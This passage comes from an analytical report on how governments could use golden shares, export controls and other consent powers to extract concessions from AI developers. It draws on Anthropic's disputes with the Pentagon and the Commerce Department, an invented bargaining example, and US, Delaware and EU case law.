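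On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the view that continued use of Claude in the department's systems was a security risk under a 2018 procurement law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met that law's definition of a supply-chain risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would.

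Meanwhile the department has been replacing Claude. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials expected in September to have moved all classified AI work to other systems by October. The original 180-day period ended on 2 September, so switching seems to have been slow for the department too, although the lawsuits may have changed its timetable.

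### Why Anthropic settled one dispute and fought the other

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand within two days of the meeting and has been in court ever since, but it settled with the Commerce Department in 18 days. This is partly because the Commerce Department could block more of its business. The Pentagon could take away its own business and some of its contractors', while the Commerce Department had shut down Anthropic's two newest models for every customer in the world.

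The Pentagon also asked for something that Anthropic cared about much more. Dropping its two limits would have permitted uses it had ruled out, whereas the Commerce Department wanted safety work that Anthropic largely supported. In June, Anthropic had a lot to gain from consent and probably little to give up, while in February it had less to gain and a lot to give up. Both differences made a settlement with the Commerce Department more likely, so comparing the two cases cannot show how much of the outcome was due to the power to block.

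Litigation was also slow. Judge Lin's final ruling came 177 days after Hegseth's decision, nearly ten times as long as the whole export dispute. Courts can issue temporary orders faster, but a company can't count on getting one, and in April the appeals court in Washington had refused to suspend the second designation. Anthropic could manage without the Pentagon's business for that long, but losing its best models for six months would have been far more damaging.

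If the administration had been willing to trade any consent for any concession, June was the obvious time to demand "any lawful use". None of the published commitments mentions the two limits, and Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in October. Either nobody tried to connect the two disputes, or Anthropic refused and the Commerce Department settled without that concession. A secret term is also possible, but it would be hard to explain why the Pentagon then kept trying to remove Claude.

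### How far the concessions strayed from the purpose of each consent

Most of the concessions OpenAI and Anthropic made to public officials were related to the consent they needed, more closely than the promises on diversity and news coverage that the Federal Communications Commission welcomed from merging companies. OpenAI's promise to stay in California is the clear exception. Microsoft was not limited to a public purpose, and it negotiated over cloud purchases and technology, as expected of an investor and supplier.

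This may be partly because AI safety is such a broad subject. The Commerce Department could ask for early access to future models on security grounds, whereas nobody could plausibly describe a broadcaster's hiring policy as part of a merger's effect on competition. Officials can ask AI developers for a great deal before a demand looks unrelated to safety, so a close connection between the demand and the purpose of the review is less reassuring than it would be in a merger case.

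The published documents may also make the concessions look more relevant than they were, because an official has good reason to write down a safety commitment and leave out a political favour. OpenAI and California stated in writing that they had no other understandings about the restructuring, but the published parts of Lutnick's letter contain no similar assurance.

In these cases, officials also had to fit their demands to an existing legal power. Jennings and Bonta needed an argument from charity law, and Lutnick had to stretch export law so far that a customer sued. A special share in an AI developer could let a state refuse a listed decision without first finding such an argument. The developer would also need the state's consent each time a listed decision came up, whereas OpenAI's restructuring happened only once.

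## What a state could demand with a veto over an AI developer

No government appears to hold a special share in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. American politicians and OpenAI have suggested giving the public a stake in such companies. Some of these proposals would create a veto, while others would only distribute profits.

### Votes for the state or dividends for the public

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026, would give the state the most power. Any company taking in more than $200 million a year from AI would have to issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held half of every class. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to create another 100, halving the existing shareholders' stake. Whenever the company issued more shares, even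 to pay employees, it would have to issue an equal number to the Treasury.

A commission of seven people would vote these shares and appoint as many directors as the votes allowed. With half the votes, it could defeat any proposal that needs a majority but could not pass one alone if every shareholder voted. Some shareholders never vote, so the commission would usually outvote the rest and could pass proposals as well as block them. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) says the commission would block decisions that hurt Americans and push for policies that help them. Roll Call (2026) judged in June that the bill was unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress.

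OpenAI's idea is much smaller. The company had discussed giving the government a 5 per cent stake and had proposed that other American AI firms do the same, according to a Financial Times story that Reuters summarised in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). The stake was worth about $43 billion at OpenAI's March valuation. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that somebody would still have to decide what votes the shares carried, and whether the nonprofit that controls OpenAI would need to renegotiate its own rights. Fortune (2026) reported that the talks centred on voluntary transfers, with the returns going to public purposes such as dividends for households. In Axios' *Trump* (2026), President Trump spoke of the public becoming "a partner" in the companies. American Action Forum's *AI* says Congress would probably have to create a fund and choose an agency to hold the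 shares.

A 5 per cent stake without special rights would give the state dividends but no veto. Wu similarly distinguishes between ownership that redistributes the gains from AI and ownership that strengthens public oversight.

A state with a veto and the 5 per cent stake would have nearly the same incentives as one with a golden share that carries no right to profits. In the earlier merger example, a 5 per cent stake lowers the price of consent only from 6 to about 5.8, while a 50 per cent stake lowers it to 2. The figure of 2 assumes that the holder wants the profits. Under Sanders's bill, the government's directors would have to promote aims such as worker welfare and public safety even at the other shareholders' expense, so a 50 per cent stake might restrain the commission much less than the formula implies.

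A profit stake could also make the state too lenient. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) noted that the government would have a financial interest when it decided whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* quotes a broader version of this objection from Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He doubts that the government, which already buys from AI companies, taxes them and investigates them, could stay neutral as an owner.

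The offer of shares may itself have been a concession. The Financial Times story appeared about a week after OpenAI had delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had first pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025, according to Fortune, so the timing is weak evidence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* raises other possible motives, including government contracts. Among other developers, Microsoft and Meta had little interest, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to a Reuters source cited in PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

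Washington has so far bought stakes in industries related to AI development. The 40 companies that Klaassen counts include makers of chips and quantum computers, and the largest early purchase was 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel. Foreign states have bought ordinary shares in the AI developers themselves. One investor, apparently a foreign sovereign fund, has equity in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to the newsletter Aroko.

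China comes closest to having a special share in a frontier developer. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all train large AI models, and the Chinese state has small special stakes in some of their subsidiaries. But it took those stakes mainly to supervise media services rather than to control AI.

### Which decisions give the state most leverage

A veto is worth more when the developer has to ask for consent often and loses a lot while it waits. The table ranks five corporate decisions by these two factors combined. The order is a judgement, and a different developer might reasonably swap neighbouring rows.

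| Decision | How often it comes up | What delay costs |
|---|---|---|
| Funding round | About once a year while spending exceeds revenue | Very high, because investors' offers expire and the money pays for everything else |
| Large computing contract | Up to several times a year | High, because the supplier can sell the chips or power to a competitor |
| Stock-market listing | Once | High for a few months, because share prices may fall before the company can sell |
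| Merger or acquisition | Irregularly | Moderate, since a developer can often hire people or build the product itself |
| Moving the headquarters or legal home | Rarely | Low, since the company keeps operating where it is |

Funding comes first because AI companies need a lot of it. When Anthropic filed for its listing on 26 October 2026, Primack (2026) observed in *Anthropic files for its IPO* that the largest AI companies need more investment because even their massive revenue isn't keeping up with spending. Anthropic had still not listed on 16 November, according to Euronews' *Five things you need to know ahead of Anthropic's IPO* (2026). A company is unusually exposed between filing and listing, because it has already announced its plans, paid its bankers and told investors when to expect the shares.

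Small differences in wording could change the ranking. A veto over "private funding rounds" would become useless once the developer went public, whereas a veto over "any issue of new shares" would continue and might cover shares given to employees as pay. A developer that needs consent for computing contracts above $100 billion might ask once in several years, but with a threshold of $1 billion it might ask every month.

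A veto over model releases would be more valuable to a state than anything else in the table, because a state that could stop every release would have little need for the other items. However, golden shares normally cover corporate decisions, not products.

### Access to models

A state could ask for several kinds of access, some of which burden the developer far more than others. Letting officials test a model before its release takes some staff time and may delay the launch by a few weeks. Giving intelligence agencies a version with fewer safeguards is a much bigger concession, because the developer has to trust officials with abilities that it withholds from its customers.

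The request most damaging to the developer would be for a copy of the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model. With them, the state could run the model on its own machines, alter it and ignore the developer's rules about its use. If somebody stole the weights from the state, the developer could not get them back.

Any kind of access to a developer's models is valuable to a government. Its specialists could look for dangerous abilities, find flaws in the software that runs power stations, or try to keep up with foreign intelligence services. But a copy of the weights loses much of its value within months, as better models appear. The state would then want another copy, and a veto it can use every year would give it regular chances to demand one.

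Handing over the weights also weakens the developer in later negotiations. While the state depends on the developer's servers, the developer can threaten to withdraw the service. Once the state has its own copy, it can wait much longer for an agreement. The cost k should include the worse terms the developer would get in those negotiations, although a company short of money may pay little attention to them.

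A demand for access to the developer's models would be the hardest of the three for outsiders to see, because governments often classify their dealings with intelligence agencies. It is also the easiest to present as a security measure, usually with good reason. A useful check is whether the access matches the stated purpose. Officials who want to test a model need it for some weeks before release, but they do not need a permanent copy or the right to use it for unrelated work such as tax inspections.

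### Favoured deployments

The state could also tell a developer which customers to serve first, or on what terms. It might demand computing capacity reserved for its own agencies, low prices for schools, a data centre in a particular region, or slower service for a company that ministers dislike.

Here k is mostly lost sales. A developer that earns $40 billion a year from its computing capacity and reserves 3 per cent of it for the state gives up about $1.2 billion a year in sales, less whatever the state pays. The benefit b may exceed this if hospitals get a service they could not otherwise obtain. If the developer builds a data centre in a minister's constituency where electricity is expensive, the benefit may be almost entirely political.

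Sometimes k is negative, because the developer gains from the deployment. A government contract brings revenue, and a school system that adopts one company's model trains a generation of users. Such a deal can benefit both the state and the developer at the expense of competitors and taxpayers. The American Action Forum worries about a related effect, in which businesses choose an AI supplier for its White House connections rather than its product. A developer would have little reason to complain about such a demand, so its silence would be poor evidence that nothing improper had happened.

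Deployments are more visible than access to models. A data centre is hard to hide, customers notice when their service slows down, and competitors look closely at subsidised prices. A government can plausibly cite security when it reserves computing for defence or emergency services. That argument is less convincing for a discount to one region, though officials could still say the discount makes the country's computing supply more resilient.

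### Political compliance in China and Russia

Political compliance could mean changing how a model answers questions about the government, reporting users who criticise it, dropping a lawsuit or praising a minister's policy. Changing the answers costs a developer almost nothing, because it can add a sentence to the hidden instructions that its model receives with every conversation, or adjust the examples it uses in training. Nearly all of k comes from what would happen if customers and staff found out.

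The benefit goes mainly to officials in power, not the public. They could still present the demand as protection against foreign disinformation, which is a real problem. Hidden instructions sometimes leak, and researchers can test for slant by comparing a model's answers to thousands of matched questions about different parties. But they may struggle to tell a slight, deliberate slant from biases models acquire by accident.

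China offers the most relevant experience. In 2020 an investor owned by Chinese state bodies bought 1 per cent of a subsidiary of the social network Weibo for about 10.7 million yuan, then roughly $1.5 million. Weibo told American investors in its annual filings that the buyer could appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors and veto some content decisions and future financings. In 2021 a similar investor bought 1 per cent of a ByteDance subsidiary that holds licences for the company's Chinese services. It also received one of three board seats, which went to a director from China's internet regulator.

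A veto lets the state block a plan that the board supports, but without a board seat the state may learn of the plan only when the company asks for consent. A director can be outvoted, but reads the papers, attends the meetings and can object to a plan before anyone outside has heard of it. An official with both a seat and a veto can object in private, and the other directors will know that the state can enforce the objection.

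It is much less clear that the stakes made either company more obedient. In 2018, three years before the state took its stake in ByteDance, regulators ordered the company to close a popular joke-sharing app. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised publicly and promised to increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. The state achieved this with its power to license and close services. ByteDance has also said that the 1 per cent stake was needed for a Chinese news licence and doesn't concern TikTok, its service abroad. The stakes may have let the state give instructions faster and less publicly, but outsiders can't easily measure that.

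A firm may grant a veto to avoid something worse, as Yandex, Russia's largest search company, did. In 2019 a member of the Russian parliament proposed a bill to limit foreign ownership of important internet companies to 20 per cent, which threatened Yandex because its parent company was Dutch and had many foreign shareholders. Yandex gave a special share to a new Public Interest Foundation, whose board included people from universities, business groups and Yandex itself. The foundation could stop any buyer from accumulating 10 per cent or more. It could also nominate two of the parent's twelve directors, who sat on a committee that could block transfers of important technology or Russian users' data. The member of parliament withdrew the bill.

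Giving the veto to a foundation may have protected Yandex from direct demands for a while, but it could not protect the company from new laws. A law in force since 2017 had already led Yandex to restrict its news service to registered media. After the invasion of Ukraine, Russia required many departing foreign owners to sell at a discount of at least half. Yandex's Dutch parent sold the Russian business in 2024 for 475 billion roubles (roughly $5 billion), a price that reflected this discount. The state obtained that concession mainly through its power to approve the owners' exit, rather than through the foundation's special share.

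In both countries, the state could already punish a company severely, so its special rights are hard to separate from that wider power. These rights would probably matter more in a country where courts and newspapers make it harder for the state to punish companies openly.

### A hypothetical $10 billion funding round

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer wants to raise money from private investors, and the state holds a golden share that gives it no profits but lets it block the funding round. Without the state's consent, the developer's best option is a smaller loan that would leave it $10 billion worse off, so V = $10 billion. The round harms nobody, so c = 0. The state can ask for any of the following.

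| Demand | k, $ billion | b, $ billion | Where the cost comes from | Can the developer afford it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of new models before release | 0.3 | 2 | Staff time and a short delay | Yes |
| Public praise for a minister's energy policy | 0.2 | 0.3 | Mild embarrassment | Yes |
| Computing reserved for state agencies for three years | 3.5 | 2.5 | Lost sales | Yes |
| A copy of the weights | 7 | 5 | $1 billion for secure facilities, plus a 10% chance of a theft that costs $60 billion | Yes |
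| An end to all limits on military use | 12 | 6 | Researchers leave for competitors | No, because of staff |
| Secretly slanted answers about the government | 14.1 | 4 | $0.1 billion to make the change, plus a 40% chance of exposure that costs $35 billion | No, because of customers |
| Release of a model that the safety committee has halted | No price | 1 | The directors have no power to agree | No, because of the charter |

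The state can combine the less costly demands. Tests, praise and reserved computing together cost the developer 4 and leave it 6 better off than without the round. Adding the weights would raise the cost to 11, and the developer would take the loan instead. If the state could dictate terms, it would demand the weights, tests and praise but not the computing. That package is worth 7.3 to the state and leaves the developer only 2.5 better off than without the round. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, under Nash's rule they would agree on the tests, praise and computing.

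Compliance with political demands depends heavily on secrecy. If the chance of exposure fell from 40 per cent to below about 28 per cent, the slanted answers would cost less than 10 and the developer could afford them. Outside testing and employees willing to speak up therefore help a developer refuse, because it can truthfully say that a secret agreement would probably come out. A developer that makes its models harder to inspect loses some of this protection.

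The losses also depend on what other developers do. Exposure costs $35 billion because customers can move to a competitor with an honest model. If the state had the same veto over every large developer and they had all agreed to the same change, customers would have fewer places to go, and exposure might cost only $15 billion. That would lower k to 6.1 and make the demand affordable. Researchers who would resign over military use would also have fewer places to go. OpenAI's proposal that every large developer give the government 5 per cent would not limit these alternatives on its own, but it would if the shares came with vetoes.

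The charter constrains managers differently from staff or customers because it can give a committee or nonprofit the final say over safety. The managers then cannot sell a release that they don't control, however much they need the money. But if the committee's members owe their jobs to the managers, a fairly large offer may still secure the release.

Real companies would not know these numbers nearly this precisely. An executive who puts the chance that the weights are stolen at 2 per cent would value that concession at $2.2 billion instead of $7 billion. Managers who need money this month may also underestimate losses that would come years later, so the model probably makes them look more cautious than they would be.

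### Would a veto add much to the powers a state already has?

A government does not need a golden share to make most of the demands in the table, because it can already cancel a developer's contracts, restrict its exports, investigate it and, in some countries, use emergency production powers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to obtain promises of early access and computing from Anthropic. The Chinese and Russian cases also suggest that a state can extract concessions without a golden share.

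Some of these powers are also stronger than a veto. Export controls took Anthropic's newest products away from paying customers, whereas a veto over funding leaves existing products on sale. If AI companies become very profitable, a state will lose most of the leverage it gets from a veto over their funding, though a veto over computing contracts might still give it some.

For the state, the most important practical advantage of a veto is that it is easy to use. The export controls on Anthropic drew public objections and a lawsuit, whereas an official can delay a funding round by not answering a letter. That also makes the threat of a veto more credible.

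The veto is also permanent, so the developer needs the state's approval each time it wants to raise money. An export order, by contrast, needs an event to justify it, and the government must choose to start the dispute.

A request for consent is private, at least until the deal is announced, so investors who hear that a funding round has slipped by two months may blame the market rather than the government. A veto is therefore particularly useful for demands that the government would not want to defend in public, which are also the least likely to concern security. A government that wants early testing of dangerous models could usually argue for it openly and use the powers it already has. The veto therefore probably adds modest leverage for obtaining model access and more for obtaining political favours.

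### What developers can use in reply

Governments increasingly rely on the AI developers whose funding they could block. A 2026 White House directive ordered national-security agencies to adopt advanced commercial models faster, according to Asianet Newsable. A state that blocks a developer's funding may slow down the tools its own analysts use every day, so c is no longer zero.

This protects the industry better than it protects any one company. The Pentagon needed months to replace Claude, but it had other suppliers. A developer has substantial leverage over the state when its model is clearly the best at something the state needs urgently, and that lead may last only until a competitor's next release. Withdrawing a service from the armed forces would also be drastic, and the government might respond with its other powers.

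**Other sources of money.** A veto over new shares applies whoever buys them, so competition among investors does little to weaken the state's position. It may even strengthen it, because better terms from investors raise V and let the state ask for more. The developer can reduce the state's leverage by using funding that doesn't need its consent, such as advance payments from customers, equipment leased from suppliers, or loans below the ceiling. If the developer in the example could borrow enough to cut V from 10 to 6, the state could no longer get the weights.

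A developer's threat to move abroad is weaker. Columbia Gorge News reported that critics of Sanders's bill said it would drive AI companies offshore. However, the bill would generally still treat a company as American for tax purposes if it moved its legal home but kept mostly the same shareholders. A golden share could also include a veto over relocation. Data centres, power contracts and thousands of employees are also difficult to move before a funding offer expires.

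Courts can help the developer even when they are slow. Suppose its $10 billion gain from the round shrinks by $1 billion a month and it is certain to win in court after six months. Suing would leave it with $4 billion, so it will reject any demand that costs more than $6 billion, including the demand for the weights, but still concede the tests and the computing. An uncertain case protects it less. With an even chance of winning, it can expect only $2 billion from the lawsuit and would concede anything that costs less than $8 billion.

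A developer can also resist a demand by making it public. This works best against the demands that are hardest to justify, since voters may support early safety tests but object to slanted answers from its AI. A listed company must disclose important events to investors, which makes a very large concession harder to hide, but a few favourable remarks about a minister would not count as important.

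Going public can also hurt the developer, because it will need the state's consent again. Anthropic fought the Pentagon openly, but a company that expects to ask the same official for approval every year has more reason to keep quiet. It may prefer to offer praise, even if it values the embarrassment at $0.2 billion, than to risk a $10 billion funding round. A state would therefore be most likely to get the small demands in the table, and outsiders would be least likely to hear about them.

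## Legal and contractual limits on trading consent for concessions

A city that can refuse a building permit, like a state that can refuse a funding round, can ask for something in return for its approval. Since the 1980s, the US Supreme Court has set limits on what a city may ask of a landowner. These are probably the most developed legal limits on trading consent for concessions, although the Court did not design them for companies.

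### Building permits and the nexus test

The California Coastal Commission would grant the Nollan family a permit to replace a small beach house with a larger one only if they let the public walk across their stretch of beach. The Commission said the larger house would block the view of the sea from the road. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the Supreme Court found no connection between this concern and the condition, because letting people already on the beach walk across it does nothing for the view from the road. The Court held that a condition must have an "essential nexus" with the harm that would justify refusing the permit. Justice Antonin Scalia compared the Commission's demand to a law that bans shouting fire in a crowded theatre but exempts anyone who pays the state $100, which would raise money rather than protect the audience.

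*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) also limited the size of a condition, requiring "rough proportionality" between the condition and the effect of the development. Florence Dolan wanted to enlarge her plumbing shop, and the city asked for part of her land, including a strip for a bicycle path. A bigger shop brings more traffic and a bicycle path might relieve some of it, so there was a nexus. But the city had not shown that the path would offset close to the amount of traffic the shop would add.

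Together, the nexus and proportionality requirements limit a city to recovering roughly its cost of consenting, c. Applied to the merger example, the same requirements would cut the price of consent from 6 to 2, however strong the holder's bargaining position.

Two later cases closed the easiest ways to avoid the test. Coy Koontz, a Florida landowner, refused either to shrink his project or to pay for improvements on public land, and the agency denied his permit, as *Leveling the Playing Field* recounts. In 2013 the Court ruled that the test covers demands for money and demands that the owner has refused. In 2024 it decided the case of George Sheetz, who had to pay a substantial traffic fee before he could put a small prefabricated home on his land. The county took the fee from a fixed schedule, according to Justia's *Sheetz v. El Dorado County* (2024), and the Court ruled that the test applies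 to legislatures as well as officials. Frost Brown Todd's *Supreme Court Holds That Constitutional Limits on Permit Conditions Apply* notes that the Court did not decide whether a fee for a whole class of properties must match the impact of development as closely as a fee for a single project.

The test would suit a corporate veto well, but the Supreme Court has developed it only for land. It rests on the Takings Clause of the Constitution, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. A court would therefore ask first whether the state had demanded property. New jobs, the end of a diversity programme and praise for a minister are not property, so the test would not cover demands for them.

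A copy of an AI model's weights might qualify as property, since the Court treated trade secrets as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). But the Court also held that Monsanto could not object to the disclosure of data it had submitted to register a pesticide if it had known at the time that the government might disclose them. In *Nollan*, Scalia distinguished that case by saying that building on your own land is not a benefit the government confers. Selling shares to a willing investor looks more like building on your own land, since a company doesn't normally need the state's permission to do it. The developer would be in a weaker position if it had agreed to the veto, because the government could then describe the weights as part of a voluntary exchange.

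### Threats against speech

The nexus test is part of a wider doctrine of *unconstitutional conditions*, which bars the government from offering a benefit on condition that the recipient give up a constitutional right, even if it could refuse the benefit altogether. In 2013, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not require American groups to adopt a policy against prostitution to receive money for fighting AIDS abroad. A state that demanded slanted answers from a developer's model in return for approving a funding round might break the same rule.

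*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerned alleged threats by Maria Vullo, then head of New York's financial regulator, which supervises insurers. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that in 2018 she met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's and offered to go easy on unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that, if the allegations were true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment by using her power over insurers to punish the NRA's advocacy. To separate persuasion from coercion, courts consider the official's wording and tone, her power over the listener, whether the listener perceived a threat, and whether she mentioned bad consequences. In 2025 an appeals court nevertheless ruled that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

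Vullo's alleged offer was a form of linkage, but the ruling protects speech, and most concessions don't involve speech. If she had asked Lloyd's to open an office in Buffalo, she might have broken other laws but probably wouldn't have violated the First Amendment. The test also depends on evidence of what the official said or wrote, and an official who leaves a request unanswered may leave no such evidence.

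The insurers settled with New York, and it was the NRA that sued. A developer that has made a concession and received its funding also has little reason to sue, so someone outside the bargain would have to discover it and show that it harmed them in order to challenge it. A person who reads a model's slanted answers would struggle to do either.

The table applies these rules to some of the demands a state might make of an AI developer.

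| Demand | Constitutional objection | How strong it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted answers about the government | The state is controlling speech | Strong, though courts have not settled when a model's answers count as its developer's speech |
| Public praise for a minister | The state is compelling speech | Strong, but hard to prove |
| A copy of the weights | The state is taking property | Uncertain |
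| Free computing for state agencies | The state is taking property | Uncertain, and weak if the state pays |
| Jobs or offices in a chosen region | No obvious one | Weak |
| Tests before a model's release | The tests go beyond what safety requires | Weak if they are limited to safety |

All of these rules restrain governments only. A private investor such as Georgetown may demand whatever contract and company law allow.

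### How hard it is to challenge the U.S. Steel share

The American government obtained its golden share in U.S. Steel through a law that lets it review foreign purchases of American businesses. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* argues that the share is lawful and that a challenge would probably fail. Under this law, the President must first find that a purchase threatens national security, but he can choose which factors matter. Courts may not review his finding, but they may review the agreement the government then makes with the companies. The agreement has to resolve the security concern, and because the government defines that concern, it can usually show that the terms address it.

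Companies can still bring constitutional claims. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a company with Chinese owners challenged an order to sell wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and reply to it. The government can correct this kind of failure by repeating the process properly, and may then reach the same decision. The article finds no sign that the government denied U.S. Steel a fair process, or that the share takes away any of the company's constitutional rights. *Ralls* is the only binding decision on the limits of this law, so the forecast has little precedent to support it, but it seems right about the terms of the share.

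A finding in 2025 that the purchase threatened security would not settle whether officials' later uses of the share are lawful. For example, it would not make it lawful for an official in 2030 to offer to approve a plant closure in return for favourable publicity. But the company would have to prove that the official made the offer, and outsiders could not easily check what the agreement allows, because it is confidential apart from the provisions that Nippon Steel has disclosed.

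The Harvard Law Review praises golden shares for their flexibility, which comes from the government's discretion. Officials can trade that discretion for concessions. If they can approve or reject each closure, for example, they can ask for something each time. A conventional security agreement contains fixed prohibitions instead. Under a flat ban on closures until 2035, officials would have no routine decision to trade, although they could still demand concessions for changing the agreement.

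The company might still prefer the golden share to a flat ban on closures. Suppose a steelmaker wants to close ten sites, each closure would save it $100 million, and eight of the ten would harm nobody. A flat ban costs it $800 million on those eight. If the government has a discretionary veto and the two sides bargain as equals, the company pays $50 million for each harmless closure and keeps $400 million. The public loses out if officials take political favours instead of money, or if they also sell consent to the two harmful closures.

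The article points out that companies accept these agreements voluntarily and can abandon a purchase if they dislike the terms. Nippon had that choice before it bought U.S. Steel, but it can no longer abandon the purchase when an official asks for something new, so its original consent offers little protection against later hold-up. The article accepts that golden shares may only rarely be the right solution and that they suit purchases of moderate risk.

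This law covers foreign purchases, so it would not by itself let the government veto an AI developer's funding round if all the investors were American. A large foreign investor could bring the round under the law.

### Who counts as a controller in Delaware

Under Delaware company law, a court could restrain a veto holder by treating it as a controlling stockholder, as the judge treated Georgetown. A controlling stockholder owes the company and its other stockholders duties that an ordinary stockholder does not.

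In March 2025 the state's legislature defined the term by statute for the first time. Under Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a controlling stockholder must meet one of three tests:

- it has a majority of the votes for directors;
- it has a right to choose directors who hold most of the board's votes;
- it has at least one-third of the votes and managerial authority, which together give it power equivalent to a majority owner's.

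A state whose only stock was a golden share with vetoes would not count as a controller, even if it could also appoint one director out of many, as in U.S. Steel. OpenAI's nonprofit probably would, because it appoints the company's directors.

The new test replaced a vaguer one. According to Pollman and Will (2025), in *The Lost History of Transaction-Specific Control*, Delaware judges had been finding control at smaller and smaller voting stakes. They found that Elon Musk, with 21.9 per cent of the votes, controlled Tesla for the purpose of his pay package, but that Larry Ellison, with more than 28 per cent, did not control Oracle. The new test's one-third minimum is easier to plan around, but none of the statutes Laster surveys on the CLS Blue Sky Blog uses that minimum. The Federal Reserve may presume that an investor with as little as 5 per cent of a bank's shares controls the bank if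 the investor also has other powers, such as contractual vetoes.

Law professors disagree about how much the 2025 statute changed the duties of investors who hold less than one-third. Kahan and Rock (2025), in *What Newly Amended DGCL §144 Says (and Does Not Say)*, argue that the definition applies only "for purposes of this section", which contains *safe harbours*, procedures that protect a controller from being sued over a deal. On their reading, an investor below one-third cannot use the safe harbours, but a judge may still find under the older case law that it controls the company. They think this is sensible policy, because a controller with a small stake keeps everything it extracts and bears little of the damage. A golden share with no right to profits is an extreme case of the same problem.

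Mirvis (2025), in *SB 21's § 144 and Controlling Stockholders*, replies that another clause rules this out by providing that nobody "shall be deemed a controlling stockholder" without meeting the statutory definition. The legislature's official summary also says that stockholders outside that definition owe no fiduciary duties. Mirvis finds it absurd that an investor with 28 per cent could face stricter rules than one with 34 per cent. He is of counsel at Wachtell Lipton, the law firm that defended the statute in court for Delaware's governor, but his reading is the more natural one. Under either reading, stockholders can still sue a veto holder that knowingly helped directors breach their duties.

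The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the statute in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* in February 2026, but left open whether someone with only vetoes could be a controller. It did not need to decide that question because Clearway's owner had a majority. A stockholder had complained that Clearway overpaid this owner when it bought an asset related to a wind project for $117 million. He argued that the legislature could not limit the remedies available to judges or apply the new rules to past deals, and the court rejected both arguments. DeSantis, in *Major Revision of Delaware General Corporation Law Upheld by Delaware Supreme Court*, expects further disputes over what "managerial authority" means.

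Even a holder that counts as a controller can now protect most deals with a single approval, either from a committee of disinterested directors or from the disinterested stockholders. Whichever group approves the deal must know the important facts. Georgetown, which misled Basho's directors, would have had trouble meeting that requirement. But a holder that openly blocked every alternative might still get the committee's approval, because the directors may prefer its terms to bankruptcy.

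A separate change made it easier to grant vetoes by contract. In February 2024 a Delaware judge struck down an agreement that required the investment bank Moelis to get its founder's consent for 18 categories of decision, holding that such sweeping rights belonged in the company's charter. *Open for Business* (Bell, Kristy and colleagues, 2026) mentions a later ruling in the case by the Delaware Supreme Court. Before that ruling, the legislature added section 122(18) to the company law. It lets a board grant consent rights to current or future stockholders by contract, in return for some payment or other benefit to the company. The board can do this without changing the charter, which would normally require a stockholder vote.

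According to the official summary in the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 313* (2024), section 122(18) relieves nobody of existing fiduciary duties. But if Mirvis is right about the 2025 statute, most stockholders who hold only vetoes owe none. A charter can also remove a board's power to sign these contracts, according to the summary. An AI developer could use such a clause to stop its managers from granting a state new vetoes without asking stockholders.

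In *Contract Rights and Control*, Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2025) would treat affirmative rights differently from vetoes. They think a stockholder that can force a merger by contract should owe duties when it uses that power, but one that can only block a merger should not. They therefore disagree with Basho's use of blocking rights as evidence of control. They concede that a holder could use vetoes to leave a board only one choice, but would leave such cases to contract law, especially the *implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing*. This is an unwritten duty that fills gaps in a contract when one side exploits a situation the parties did not foresee.

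The implied covenant may help a company like Zync if its investor did use a veto solely to harm it. The covenant is much less useful against ordinary leverage, because the company could usually have foreseen that an investor would refuse consent to get better terms. In an earlier case that Fisch and Davidoff Solomon cite, a judge let a stockholder block a dividend and held that the covenant did not require the stockholder to give up its contractual rights.

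Fiduciary duties under Delaware law may not bind the federal government. When the Federal Reserve Bank of New York rescued the insurer AIG in 2008, the government received almost 80 per cent of AIG's equity. A large shareholder sued the bank for breaching its duties under Delaware law. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that state fiduciary law could not apply to the rescue because it would conflict with the bank's federal role. The ruling concerned a financial emergency, but it suggests that a federal holder of a golden share would have good arguments against a similar claim.

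### Why Belgium's golden share survived

EU law restrains state holders more directly. The EU treaties protect the free movement of capital, which a golden share can restrict by discouraging investors from other countries. A government may defend its veto on grounds such as public security, but it must show that the veto is suitable for that purpose and goes no further than necessary.

In June 2002 the European Court of Justice ruled against France and for Belgium on the same day in cases about golden shares. France's share required ministers to approve any investor that went above 10, 20 or 33.3 per cent of the oil company Elf-Aquitaine, and it allowed them to oppose the sale of certain subsidiaries. The court accepted that France had a legitimate interest in securing oil supplies during a crisis, but it ruled against the share because the rules did not specify when ministers would grant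 or refuse approval.

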